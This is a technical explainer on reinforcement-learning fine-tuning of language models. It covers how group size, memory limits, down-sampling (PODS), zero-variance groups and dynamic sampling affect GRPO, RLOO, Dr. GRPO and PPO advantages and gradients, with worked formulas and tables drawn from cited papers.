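Another way to keep the backward pass small is to generate many responses and train on only some of them. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) call their version Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling (PODS) in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*. They motivate it with measurements on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained on eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. Without gradient accumulation, updates ran out of memory beyond 32 responses per GPU. Generation still worked at 512 responses per GPU, where the time per token was 21 times lower than at 8.

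PODS generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the m whose rewards have the highest variance. Xu and colleagues prove that this subset consists of some of the highest rewards and some of the lowest, because swapping a middle response for one further from the mean never reduces the variance. PODS can therefore find the subset by sorting the rewards and trying each split between top and bottom. When rewards are only 0 or 1, it keeps m/2 right and m/2 wrong answers, or as close to that as the group allows. PODS then recomputes the advantages within the subset.

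The speed-up in the table is the time GRPO took to get within 1% of its best test accuracy, divided by the time PODS took to reach the same accuracy. The single-GPU runs used LoRA on a 48 GB L40S, and the others trained the whole model.

| GPUs, model and task | GRPO trains on | PODS trains on | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 L40S, Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 16 | 16 of 64 | 2.0 |
| 1 L40S, Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 8 | 16 of 64 | 3.0 |
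| 1 L40S, Qwen2.5 3B, MATH | 16 | 8 of 32 | 2.0 |
| 1 L40S, Qwen2.5 3B, chemistry | 16 | 16 of 64 | 1.8 |
| 8 H100s, Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 512, accumulated | 128 of 512 | 1.7 |
| 8 A100s, Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 512, accumulated | 128 of 512 | 1.7 |

In their single-GPU runs, Xu and colleagues sized the training batch to fit in memory and never accumulated gradients. These runs show that training on 16 responses chosen from 64 beats generating only 16, but not whether it beats training on all 64 in four micro-batches, which is the comparison an experimenter with one GPU would want. The largest speed-up also comes from the one run where GRPO trained on half as many responses as PODS, although the text describes the two batch sizes as equal.

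The eight-GPU runs do compare PODS with accumulation, and PODS was 1.7 times faster. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to accumulation's extra communication between GPUs, which wouldn't occur on a single GPU. The rest of the saving comes from running the backward pass on a quarter of the responses, and should carry over to a single GPU.

PODS doesn't compute the same update more cheaply, though. For right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update on one prompt (leaving out clipping and the drift penalty) works out to

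√(p̂(1 − p̂)) × (R − W)

where p̂ is the share of right answers in the group, R is the average gradient of the log-probability over the right answers, and W is the average over the wrong ones. If 8 of 64 answers are right, the factor in front is 0.33. PODS with m = 16 keeps the 8 right answers and 8 of the 56 wrong ones, so p̂ becomes 0.5 and the factor becomes 0.5. For a prompt where half the answers were right to begin with, the factor is 0.5 either way. Selection therefore makes hard prompts count about one and a half times as much as before, compared with prompts of medium difficulty, and it does the same for easy ones.

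Choosing 16 of the 64 responses at random would not have this effect. As Xu and colleagues point out, it gives the same update on average as ordinary GRPO with 16 responses. It also performed worse than selection by variance in their tests. A random 16 would contain only about 2 of the 8 right answers, which makes R much noisier. Selection by variance therefore has good reason to help, but it is still a different training method from ordinary GRPO.

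In these experiments, a response could earn 1 point for a correct answer, 1 for its format and up to 1 for placing its tags correctly. A wrong answer in perfect format would score 2, while a wrong answer in a broken format might score 0. PODS would keep the badly formatted answer and often discard the well-formatted one, so well-formatted mistakes would be underrepresented in the training data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selection changes the distribution of training responses and that PODS "behaves off-policy". Anyone comparing GRPO with RLOO or PPO would have to treat GRPO with PODS as a separate method.

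### What memory does and doesn't force

Gradient accumulation and generation in rounds let the group size G and the response batch B exceed the number of responses that fit in GPU memory at once.

At a fixed number of prompts, going from 8 to 64 responses each makes the backward passes take about eight times as long. Generation slows down by less when the GPU has room to produce more responses at once. In a fixed number of GPU hours, the run might then get an eighth to a quarter as many updates. Small, frequent updates may well be the better use of those hours, but choosing them to save time needs a different justification from "the larger batch didn't fit".

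Gradient accumulation could have avoided many of the cuts in responses per update that experimenters blame on memory. Yadav and colleagues used 12 to 20 responses per update in their MATH runs. With four accumulation steps, they could have used 48 to 80 on the same 40 GB card, though each update would have taken roughly four times as long. Other cuts come from a library's rule or default setting.

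Memory does force a cut when even one response is too long for the backward pass. In the 24 GB example with full fine-tuning and no chunking, that happens at about 4,600 tokens. The micro-batch is already 1, so a smaller group wouldn't free any memory. The experimenter can try chunking the logits first. If that isn't enough, they have to find a larger card or change the experiment by shortening the responses, switching to LoRA or using a smaller model. Just below the limit, each response fits but needs its own backward pass, so a large group is possible but may be too slow to be worth running.

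Unsloth tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an 80 GB H100, where the weights alone take about 64 GB. With LoRA and two responses per prompt, the longest sequence that fit was 3,600 tokens without Standby and 6,144 with it. GRPO needs at least two responses per prompt, so only the sequence length could be cut further.

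## What does a smaller group do to the advantages?

RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO all use the group's own rewards to estimate how well the model does on a prompt. With fewer responses, that estimate is noisier, and so are the advantages. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so a smaller group changes how much each prompt counts.

### A noisier baseline

Let v be the variance of the reward over all the responses the model could give to a single prompt. σ is still the standard deviation within one sampled group. If rewards are 0 or 1, v = p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, the probability that the model answers the prompt correctly.

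The RLOO advantage of response i is rᵢ − bᵢ, where the baseline bᵢ is the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses. The reward has variance v, and the mean of G − 1 independent rewards has variance v/(G − 1). Since the model samples the responses independently, the two variances add up:

Var(Aᵢ) = v + v/(G − 1) = v × G/(G − 1)

If the prompt's expected reward were known exactly, the variance would be v. Estimating the expected reward from the group multiplies this variance by G/(G − 1).

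| Group size G | Variance factor G/(G − 1) | Typical error of the baseline at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1.14 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 0.13 |

Going from 16 responses per prompt to 8 adds little noise to the advantages. With 2 responses, the baseline is just the other response's reward, which is as noisy as the reward it is subtracted from. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the group grows, GRPO's performance approaches that of an algorithm with a perfect baseline.

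The gradient for one prompt averages over its G responses, so its noise variance is roughly proportional to v/(G − 1). Cutting the group from 8 to 2 makes the variance about seven times as large, with a factor of 4 from having a quarter as many responses and a factor of 1.75 from the worse baseline. Sampling four times as many prompts would offset only the factor of 4, leaving the variance about 1.75 times as large as it was with groups of 8.

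On hard prompts, a baseline from a very small group can be worse than no baseline. With 0/1 rewards and no baseline, the mean square of the advantage equals the pass rate, p. With RLOO and groups of size G, it is p(1 − p) × G/(G − 1), which is lower only if p is above 1/G. At a pass rate of 0.2, the mean square is 0.20 without a baseline, 0.32 with groups of 2 and 0.18 with groups of 8. In a group of 2 with one right answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −1, whereas without a baseline it would get 0. Using no baseline is the same as using a baseline of zero, which is close to the pass rate on a hard prompt.

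When each prompt has few responses, the baseline can also use rewards from other prompts in the batch. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) proposes a baseline that mixes the mean reward of the prompt's other responses with the mean reward of the batch. The batch mean gets more weight when there are fewer responses per prompt. In a synthetic test of a similar baseline, *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) reports 45–50% less gradient variance than RLOO with 2 responses per prompt and 20–25% less with 4.

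According to the variance factors in the table, even a perfect baseline would save only 50% and 25%, so these results are close to the best possible. Savings on real math problems are probably smaller because their pass rates range from 0 to 1, which makes the batch mean a poor estimate for many problems.

### Why the gradient is still right on average

Let sᵢ be the gradient of log π(yᵢ | x), the direction that makes response i more likely. Over the model's own responses, this direction averages to zero:

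Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so sᵢ, the gradient of response i's log-probability, averages to zero. RLOO's baseline bᵢ doesn't depend on response i, so bᵢsᵢ also averages to zero. Subtracting the baseline therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged at any group size of 2 or more. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) contains the same proof.

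Dr. GRPO's average gradient is (G − 1)/G times the true one, because the group mean subtracted from each response's reward includes that reward with a weight of 1/G. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calls this a bias. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) considers Dr. GRPO "practically equivalent" to RLOO because the factor has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

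The same factor explains why Dr. GRPO's advantages have lower variance than RLOO's. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that an advantage computed with the group mean has variance v × (G − 1)/G. For groups of 2, this is v/2, a quarter of RLOO's 2v. But Dr. GRPO's signal is also half of RLOO's, so the lower variance doesn't make the signal easier to distinguish from the noise.

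The factor does matter if another part of the loss keeps its size. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, GRPO normally adds the drift penalty to the loss, while RLOO subtracts it from the reward. If an experimenter using Dr. GRPO cuts the group from 16 to 2, the reward part of the average gradient falls from 15/16 to 1/2 of its true size, but a penalty in the loss does not shrink. With the same beta, the penalty then counts almost twice as much relative to the reward. TRL's default beta of zero avoids this.

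The proof also assumes that the responses come from the model being trained. Han and Hu show that if the software clips the probability ratios of individual tokens, the directions no longer average to zero and subtracting the group mean generally introduces a bias. A larger group doesn't remove this bias, because the average baseline is the same at every group size.

### How dividing by σ weights the prompts

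Suppose k of the G responses are right, with 0/1 rewards. The group's standard deviation is then σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show that GRPO gives each right response an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G − k)). With R and W again the averages of sᵢ over the right and the wrong responses, the group's gradient takes the form already seen with PODS:

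(1/G) × [k√((G − k)/k) R − (G − k)√(k/(G − k)) W] = √(k(G − k))/G × (R − W) = σ(R − W)

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, σ, and σ is also the weight on the group's gradient. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the weight is σ². In RLOO it is σ² × G/(G − 1), where G is the group size.

The number of right responses varies from one sample to the next, so the weight for a given prompt is an average over k. Let ∇p be the gradient of the pass rate, the direction that raises p fastest. R equals ∇p/p on average and W equals −∇p/(1 − p), so their difference is ∇p/(p(1 − p)). GRPO's average gradient for the prompt is therefore w × ∇p, with

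w = E[σ] / (p(1 − p))

E[σ] = Σ (G choose k) × pᵏ(1 − p)ᴳ⁻ᵏ × √(k(G − k))/G, summed over k = 1 to G − 1

RLOO is unbiased, so w = 1 for every prompt and group size. For GRPO with G = 2, only k = 1 contributes, so E[σ] = 2p(1 − p) × 0.5 = p(1 − p). This also gives w = 1, so GRPO follows the plain gradient of the pass rate. In a very large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), and w approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises as p approaches 0 or 1. The table compares a hard prompt with a medium one.

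| Group size G | w at p = 0.5 | w at p = 0.1 | Relative weight of the hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 2.33 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 1.93 | 2.85 | 1.47 |
| no limit | 2.00 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

For example, with G = 16, E[σ] is 0.256 at p = 0.1 and 0.484 at p = 0.5. Dividing these by p(1 − p), which is 0.09 and 0.25, gives 2.85 and 1.93, so the hard prompt has 1.47 times the weight of the p = 0.5 prompt. An easy prompt with p = 0.9 has the same weight as one with p = 0.1.

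Small groups contain too few answers to distinguish hard prompts from medium ones, so dividing by σ doesn't favor the hard ones. Any group of 2 that produces a gradient has one right and one wrong answer, whether the pass rate is 0.1 or 0.5, so σ is always 0.5. In a group of 16, a hard prompt typically has one or two right answers and a medium prompt about eight, so the hard prompt has a smaller σ and dividing by it boosts that prompt's advantages more.

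Even with G = 16, the hard prompt doesn't necessarily get a larger update than the medium one, because the weight multiplies ∇p, which tends to be small when the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

The columns for w also show that GRPO's average gradient at p = 0.5 is about half as large with groups of 2 as with groups of 16, so the warning about a fixed drift penalty applies to GRPO too.

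Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems, using the pass rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would receive 13.9% of the total gradient under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups. In a simulated run with groups of 8, the shares were 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO. Most of GRPO's shift toward extreme problems therefore disappeared at a group size many experimenters consider normal.

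### Does GRPO lose anything when the weighting disappears?

With GRPO, changing the group size changes the quantity that training maximizes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this quantity for any group size. As the group grows, it approaches the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, where p is the pass rate on a prompt. The usual derivation, for example in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), uses the true mean and standard deviation of the reward in place of the group's, so it doesn't hold for small groups. With groups of 2 or 3, GRPO maximizes the average pass rate, as RLOO and Dr. GRPO do at every group size.

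Both quantities are highest when the model solves every prompt, so they differ only in how much weight they give each prompt before the model reaches that point. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine or any other transformation to the plain pass rate.

Bay and Yearick view the arcsine weighting more favorably. They define a group's "fidelity" as the share of the large-group GRPO gradient that it achieves on average. Reaching 95% fidelity takes 11 responses for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and 69 for one with a pass rate of 0.05. These numbers matter only if the goal is the arcsine weighting. A group of 2 has a fidelity of 50% at p = 0.5, but its average gradient is exactly the gradient of the pass rate.

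In their simulation, GRPO raised the hardest quarter of prompts to a mean pass rate of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Each of the 6,000 prompts had its own one-parameter model, so progress on one prompt couldn't affect another. GRPO also weights prompts by σ and Dr. GRPO by σ², and because σ never exceeds 0.5, GRPO's weight is at least twice as large. At equal learning rates, GRPO would take larger steps on every prompt, which may explain part of its lead. The simulation is weak evidence that a language model benefits from the weighting.

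Small groups also avoid dividing by a small σ, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns can make gradients unstable. With 0/1 rewards, the smallest nonzero σ is 0.5 for groups of 2, 0.43 for groups of 4 and 0.24 for groups of 16. The largest possible advantage in a group of size G is √(G − 1), which is 1 for groups of 2 and 3.9 for groups of 16.

### Groups of 2 and 3 make three methods the same

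The table lists the weight of R − W in every kind of group that produces a gradient, for G up to 4.

| Group size G | Right responses | GRPO | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO ÷ RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1 or 3 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

With groups of 2, GRPO and RLOO compute identical advantages, and Dr. GRPO's are half as large. With groups of 3, GRPO's advantages are always √2 times RLOO's, because a group with one right answer has the same reward standard deviation as a group with two. At either size, the ratio between the methods' advantages is the same for every group in the batch, so the three gradients point in the same direction in each update.

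GRPO and RLOO begin to differ at G = 4, where a group can be split evenly or unevenly. Compared with RLOO, GRPO gives a group with one right answer 15% more weight relative to an evenly split group. This rises to 51% at G = 8 and 107% at G = 16. The difference at G = 4 is smaller when averaged over the possible groups, with no prompt's expected weight more than about 7% above that of a prompt with p = 0.5.

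The equivalence at G = 2 and 3 depends on several assumptions:

- Rewards are 0 or 1.
- Each rollout batch is used for one update, so there is no clipping.
- No method divides a response's loss by its length.
- There is no drift penalty.
- ε, the small constant that many programs add to σ to avoid dividing by zero, is negligible.

If all three methods used the same clipping rule, clipping alone wouldn't break the equivalence, because the rule depends on the advantage's sign, not its size. The equivalence more often fails because responses vary in length, which makes the original GRPO loss differ from Dr. GRPO's even at G = 2.

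An experiment with groups of 2 or 3 and 0/1 rewards therefore can't show whether dividing by σ helps. If GRPO beats RLOO in such a run, the cause must be chance or a difference in loss averaging, penalty or clipping. With groups of 4, as in the single-GPU runs of Yadav and colleagues, the division has such a small effect that random variation between runs could easily hide it.

Users should also check whether their software standardizes RLOO's advantages within each group. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that this turns them into GRPO's advantages at any group size, because the factor G/(G − 1) cancels.

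### Graded rewards from a reward model

Reward models typically score responses on a continuous scale, and the equivalence then fails even at G = 2. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that in a group of 2, GRPO's advantages are always +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse one, because dividing by σ removes the size of the gap between their rewards.

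| Rewards of the two responses | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | ±0.80 | ±0.40 | ±1 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | ±0.01 | ±0.005 | ±1 |

If the two responses in a group of two are almost equally good, the reward model's errors may decide which one scores higher, and GRPO then trains on that difference as strongly as if it were large. In a larger group, σ also depends on the other responses' rewards, so two nearly equal responses usually get nearly equal advantages.

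Losing the gap between rewards can even reverse what the model learns. Suppose a cautious style of answer always scores 0.6, while a bold style scores 1.0 40% of the time and 0.5 otherwise. RLOO favors the bold style because its average is higher, at 0.7. But the cautious style scores higher in 60% of direct comparisons, so GRPO with groups of 2 favors it instead. Vojnovic and Yun show that in very large groups GRPO depends on the average reward divided by its standard deviation, which would favor the bold style again.

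The distortion from the division can rise and fall as groups grow, rather than fading steadily. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds this pattern with rewards that include a bonus for diversity. For groups of 4 and 8, trained 9-billion-parameter models came within 0.01 of the calculated result. These rewards depend on the other responses in the group, so the pattern may not carry over to ordinary reward models.

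Graded rewards also allow an advantage to have the wrong sign. A response that scores above the model's average gets a negative advantage if the rest of its group has a higher mean reward than it does. For normally distributed rewards, a response half a standard deviation above the model's average has a 31% chance of getting a negative advantage in a group of 2, 19% in a group of 4, 9% in a group of 8 and 3% in a group of 16. This can't happen with 0/1 rewards, because the group mean is never above 1 or below 0.

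*MC-GRPO* (2026) attributes poor training with small groups to such sign flips, and replaces the group mean with the median, which a single extreme reward moves much less than it moves the mean. As evidence, it reports that accuracy on GSM8K fell as the experimenters deliberately flipped more signs. This doesn't show that natural flips do as much harm, because flipping a random 10% of signs shrinks the average gradient by 20%, while the flips from RLOO's baseline leave the average gradient correct and only add noise. The median also can't help a group of 2, where it equals the mean.

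Larger groups don't make the scores themselves more accurate. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates that subtracting the mean of a group of G samples leaves a fraction 1 − 1/G of the variance from a judge's random errors, which is half for groups of 2 and 94% for groups of 16. The same fraction of the variance from real differences in quality remains, so the ratio of error to signal is the same at either size.

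### PPO depends on the batch instead

PPO compares each response with the critic's prediction, so its advantages don't depend on G. Their quality depends on the critic's accuracy. At the start of a response, with λ = 1, the critic is a better baseline than the rest of the group if its typical error is smaller. At p = 0.5, a critic with a typical error of 0.25 is more accurate than the baseline from a group of 2 or 4, whose typical errors are 0.50 and 0.29, but less accurate than the baseline from a group of 8, whose typical error is 0.19. With very small groups, even a mediocre critic may therefore give PPO less noisy advantages than RLOO.

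A smaller response batch B can still affect PPO if the program divides the advantages by their standard deviation over the batch. For roughly normal advantages, the estimate of that standard deviation is typically off by 18% with 16 responses and 3% with 512. The error is the same for every response in the batch, so it randomly changes the size of the update but, unlike GRPO's division, doesn't favor some prompts over others.

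The critic learns from the same responses as the model. With a smaller B, each of its updates is noisier, and after the same number of updates it has trained on fewer examples, so its early predictions may stay poor for longer. If λ is below 1, these errors also bias the model's gradient. Setting G to 1 gives the critic more varied examples, but it can't make up for having fewer responses in total.

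## How often does a small group give no gradient?

A group whose responses are all correct or all incorrect adds nothing to the gradient in RLOO, GRPO or Dr. GRPO. This happens more often with smaller groups.

### The chance of a zero-variance group

Because the model samples its responses independently, all G responses to a prompt with pass rate p are right with probability pᴳ, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. These two outcomes exclude each other, so

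P(zero variance) = pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Pass rate p | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.02 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged, so a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 gives a zero-variance group as often as one with a pass rate of 0.1. An all-correct group matters little when the model already solves the prompt nine times out of ten, because there isn't much left to improve. An all-wrong group on a hard prompt is a greater loss, because the model gets no correct answer to learn from where it has the most room to improve.

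The formula also shows for which prompts most small groups give no gradient. With groups of 16, more than half the groups are mixed (some right, some wrong) for any pass rate between about 0.04 and 0.96. With groups of 8 the range is 0.08 to 0.92, and with groups of 4 it is 0.16 to 0.84. Groups of 2 are mixed at most half the time, whatever the pass rate. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes groups of 4 at a pass rate of 0.2 as usually unanimous, but by the formula only 41% of them are.

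This matters when an experimenter reuses a dataset that someone else filtered with larger groups. A problem that a model solved once in 16 attempts passes a filter for "sometimes solved", but its pass rate is roughly 0.06, so about 77% of groups of 4 would have no gradient.

### One batch of 64 responses, split two ways

An experimenter can divide 64 responses among 32 prompts with 2 responses each, or among 8 prompts with 8 responses each. In this example, every prompt has a pass rate of 0.1.

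| | 32 × 2 | 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a group is mixed | 18% | 57% |
| Mixed groups, on average | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Responses with a nonzero advantage | 11.5 | 36 |
| Right answers among them | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Wrong answers among them | 5.8 | 30 |

The number of responses with a nonzero advantage is sometimes called the effective batch size. It is three times as large for groups of 8 as for pairs, but the last two rows show that this overstates the difference. Both splits produce 6.4 right answers on average, and with pairs, only the few in all-right pairs get zero advantage. The extra responses that groups of 8 use are mostly wrong answers, which are plentiful at this pass rate.

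By the variance estimate in the previous section, the gradient from 32 pairs is about 1.75 times as noisy as the gradient from 8 groups of 8, not three times. That factor already includes the effect of the zero-variance groups, so treating them as an additional loss would count them twice.

### More noise and smaller steps, but no bias

In RLOO, the groups that have a gradient compensate exactly, on average, for those that don't. A mixed pair moves the model by 0.5 × (R − W), where R and W are again the average gradients of the log-probability over the right and wrong answers. At a pass rate of 0.1, 18% of pairs are mixed, so the average weight on R − W is 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09. With groups of 8, 57% are mixed and their average weight is 0.158, which again gives 0.09. Both results equal p(1 − p), the weight on R − W in the gradient of the pass rate p.

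With small groups, this average consists of many zeros and a few large contributions, which makes the gradient noisy. The same happens in GRPO, except that dividing by σ changes the weights of the mixed groups.

Responses with zero advantage also shrink the gradient, because the software normally includes them when it divides the loss by the number of responses or tokens in the batch. If it divided only by responses with a nonzero advantage, the gradient in the example would be about 1.8 times as large with groups of 8 and 5.6 times as large with pairs. AdamW would cancel most of this factor if it were constant, but the number of mixed groups varies between batches. With 32 pairs, it averages 5.8 and could easily be 3 or 8 in a particular batch.

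A very small batch may contain no mixed groups. Bay and Yearick calculate from the pass rates on Big-Math that 59% of groups of 4 would have zero variance. With 4 prompts per update, as in the single-H200 run described earlier, about one update in eight would then have no reward gradient. AdamW would still change the weights in such an update, using its running average of earlier gradients.

A zero-variance group still produces a gradient if the loss includes a drift penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 MATH problems, each of which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered all right or all wrong in 512 attempts. The advantages were zero, so the updates came mainly from the penalty. With two samples per prompt and a pass rate of 0.1, 82% of groups would contribute only the penalty's gradient.

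### How common they are in real runs

On Big-Math, the share of zero-variance groups falls from 59% with groups of 4 to 44% with 8, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. It can't fall below 11.2%, because the model that Bay and Yearick used solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 recorded attempts and 4.0% in none. When they drew groups of 8 directly from the recorded attempts, 43% had zero variance, close to the formula's 44%, so the formula's assumptions cause little error here.

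These figures describe a fixed model, but pass rates usually rise during training. Hard prompts start to give mixed groups, while prompts of medium difficulty become easy and stop giving them. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only right answers kept growing during training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH with groups of 8, in which 53.6% of steps produced zero-variance groups early in training, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. These are shares of steps, so they equal shares of groups only if each step handled one group.

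Three other papers report measurements from runs that tested remedies for the problem: *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), and *Where to Spend Rollouts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Run | Responses per prompt | All wrong | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
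| Zhang, Yao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 8 | about 30% | not given |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | first 8 | 15% | 51% |
| Zhang, Han and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, GRPO | 16 | 34% | not given |
| Zhang, Han and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, GRPO | 16 | 24% | not given |

Whether all-right or all-wrong groups are more common depends on how hard the problems are for the model. In the run by Wang, Li and colleagues, two-thirds of prompts had no variance in reward after 8 responses, mostly because the model had already mastered them. Harder problems might help more there than larger groups.

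The training method also affects how often a group gives no gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that gives hard prompts more weight than GRPO or RLOO does. In its runs on mazes and GSM8K, the model trained with this method found at least one right answer for more prompts, and the gap persisted as training continued.

Small datasets make the problem worse because the model sees each prompt so often. In a safety-training experiment in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model trained with GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. With 8 prompts per step and 300 steps, the model saw each of the 30 prompts about 80 times. The paper attributes the failure to the model soon giving eight equally good answers to most of them. This is plausible, but the experimenters didn't record how many groups had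 zero variance.

### Sampling until the batch is full

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which discards zero-variance groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains the intended number of mixed groups. If a share z of groups has zero variance, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − z) times as many responses on average.

| Group size G | Oversampling at p = 0.1 | Responses generated per mixed group at p = 0.1 | Oversampling on Big-Math |
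|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 11 | – |
| 4 | 2.9 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 20 | 1.5 |

Oversampling needs nearly the same number of samples to get one mixed group with G = 2 as with G = 4, even though it discards more groups when G = 2. At a pass rate of 0.1, the model needs about ten attempts to produce a right answer, regardless of group size.

Dynamic sampling needs more responses as training progresses and more prompts become easy. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of 8, it needed 3.5 times as many responses over the run.

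*DAPO* reports its largest single gain from dynamic sampling. Adding it as the last of several changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, from 42% to 50%. *DAPO* also reports that training didn't take much longer overall, because a few very long responses determine generation time and the model needed fewer updates. On a single GPU that is already generating as many responses as it can, the extra sampling would make generation take longer, about 2.4 times as long with groups of 4 on Big-Math.

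Dynamic sampling also got extra responses in the comparison that showed the gain. In Zhang, Yao and colleagues' experiments with groups of 8, dynamic sampling generated responses to 1,536 prompts per step, while plain GRPO generated responses to 512. Generation took about 500 seconds instead of 250, and the average score on four math benchmarks rose from 42.2 to 42.9. When Zhang, Han and colleagues gave both methods the same number of generated responses, the gain on math nearly disappeared. Accuracy was 34.1% with dynamic sampling and 34.0% without it for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 47.5% and 46.9% for the 7-billion one. Training on fewer responses still saved 21–25% of the computation. The gap was larger on programming problems, where accuracy was 25.2% with dynamic sampling and 23.8% without it.

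On one GPU, it is therefore fairer to compare methods by generated responses or GPU hours than by updates. For the same number of updates, the method with dynamic sampling would use two or three times as much data.

Dynamic sampling also changes which prompts fill the batch. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset have a pass rate of 0.5 and the other half have a pass rate of 0.02. With groups of 4, 88% of groups are mixed at a pass rate of 0.5 and 8% at 0.02, so the harder prompts make up only about 8% of a filled batch.

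Filtering doesn't reduce the influence of hard prompts, because the discarded groups had no gradient anyway. If the loss averages over responses and has no drift penalty, filtering multiplies the average gradient by 1/(1 − z), where z is the fraction of groups discarded, and leaves its direction unchanged. Filtering does make the model go through the dataset more often in the same number of updates, and any drift penalty no longer acts on the discarded groups.

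Before generating any responses, *LEEPS* (2026) selects prompts that are likely to give mixed groups, which avoids the extra responses. But a skipped prompt has no chance to produce a rare right answer, so this kind of selection changes how much each prompt counts.

A buffer has much the same effect as dynamic sampling and suits a small GPU well. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) trained a model to write formal proofs, with 32 attempts per theorem. Its software stores responses with nonzero advantages and updates the model only when it has enough of them. An experimenter with room for 16 responses at a time could keep sampling groups of 4 until the buffer holds, say, 16 mixed groups. The extra rounds take more time but no extra GPU memory for the backward pass. Any responses left over after an update come from a slightly older model, so the software should discard them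 or correct for the difference.

### Giving some prompts more responses

Dynamic sampling still generates G responses for every prompt, including prompts it later discards. Several methods instead stop sampling early on some prompts and generate more responses for others.

AR3PO, the method of Zhang, Yao and colleagues, samples four responses to each prompt and four more only if the first four are all wrong. If all eight are wrong, AR3PO replaces one with a correct response from earlier in training, if it has one. This gives the other seven negative advantages, and in the main experiments the model trains only on those seven. With an average of 5.7 responses per prompt, AR3PO scored 43.1, slightly above both GRPO and dynamic sampling, and generation took about 200 seconds per step. The differences in score are too small to mean much, but the time saved is substantial. Reusing old responses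 helps only once prompts repeat, which happens sooner with a small dataset.

AERO, from Zhang, Han and colleagues, has a budget of 16 responses per prompt and works in four steps:

- It samples 8 responses to every prompt.
- Prompts with no right answer get two more responses at a time, until one is right or the shared budget runs out.
- If less than half the responses to a prompt are right, AERO keeps the right ones and an equal number of wrong ones.
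- For prompts that still have zero variance, it replaces the group mean with (c + 1)/(n + 2), where c is the number of right answers among n responses.

Because of the last step, the baseline is never exactly 0 or 1. After eight wrong answers it is 0.1, so each answer gets a small negative advantage. The baseline that mixes in the batch mean, described in the previous section, has a similar effect.

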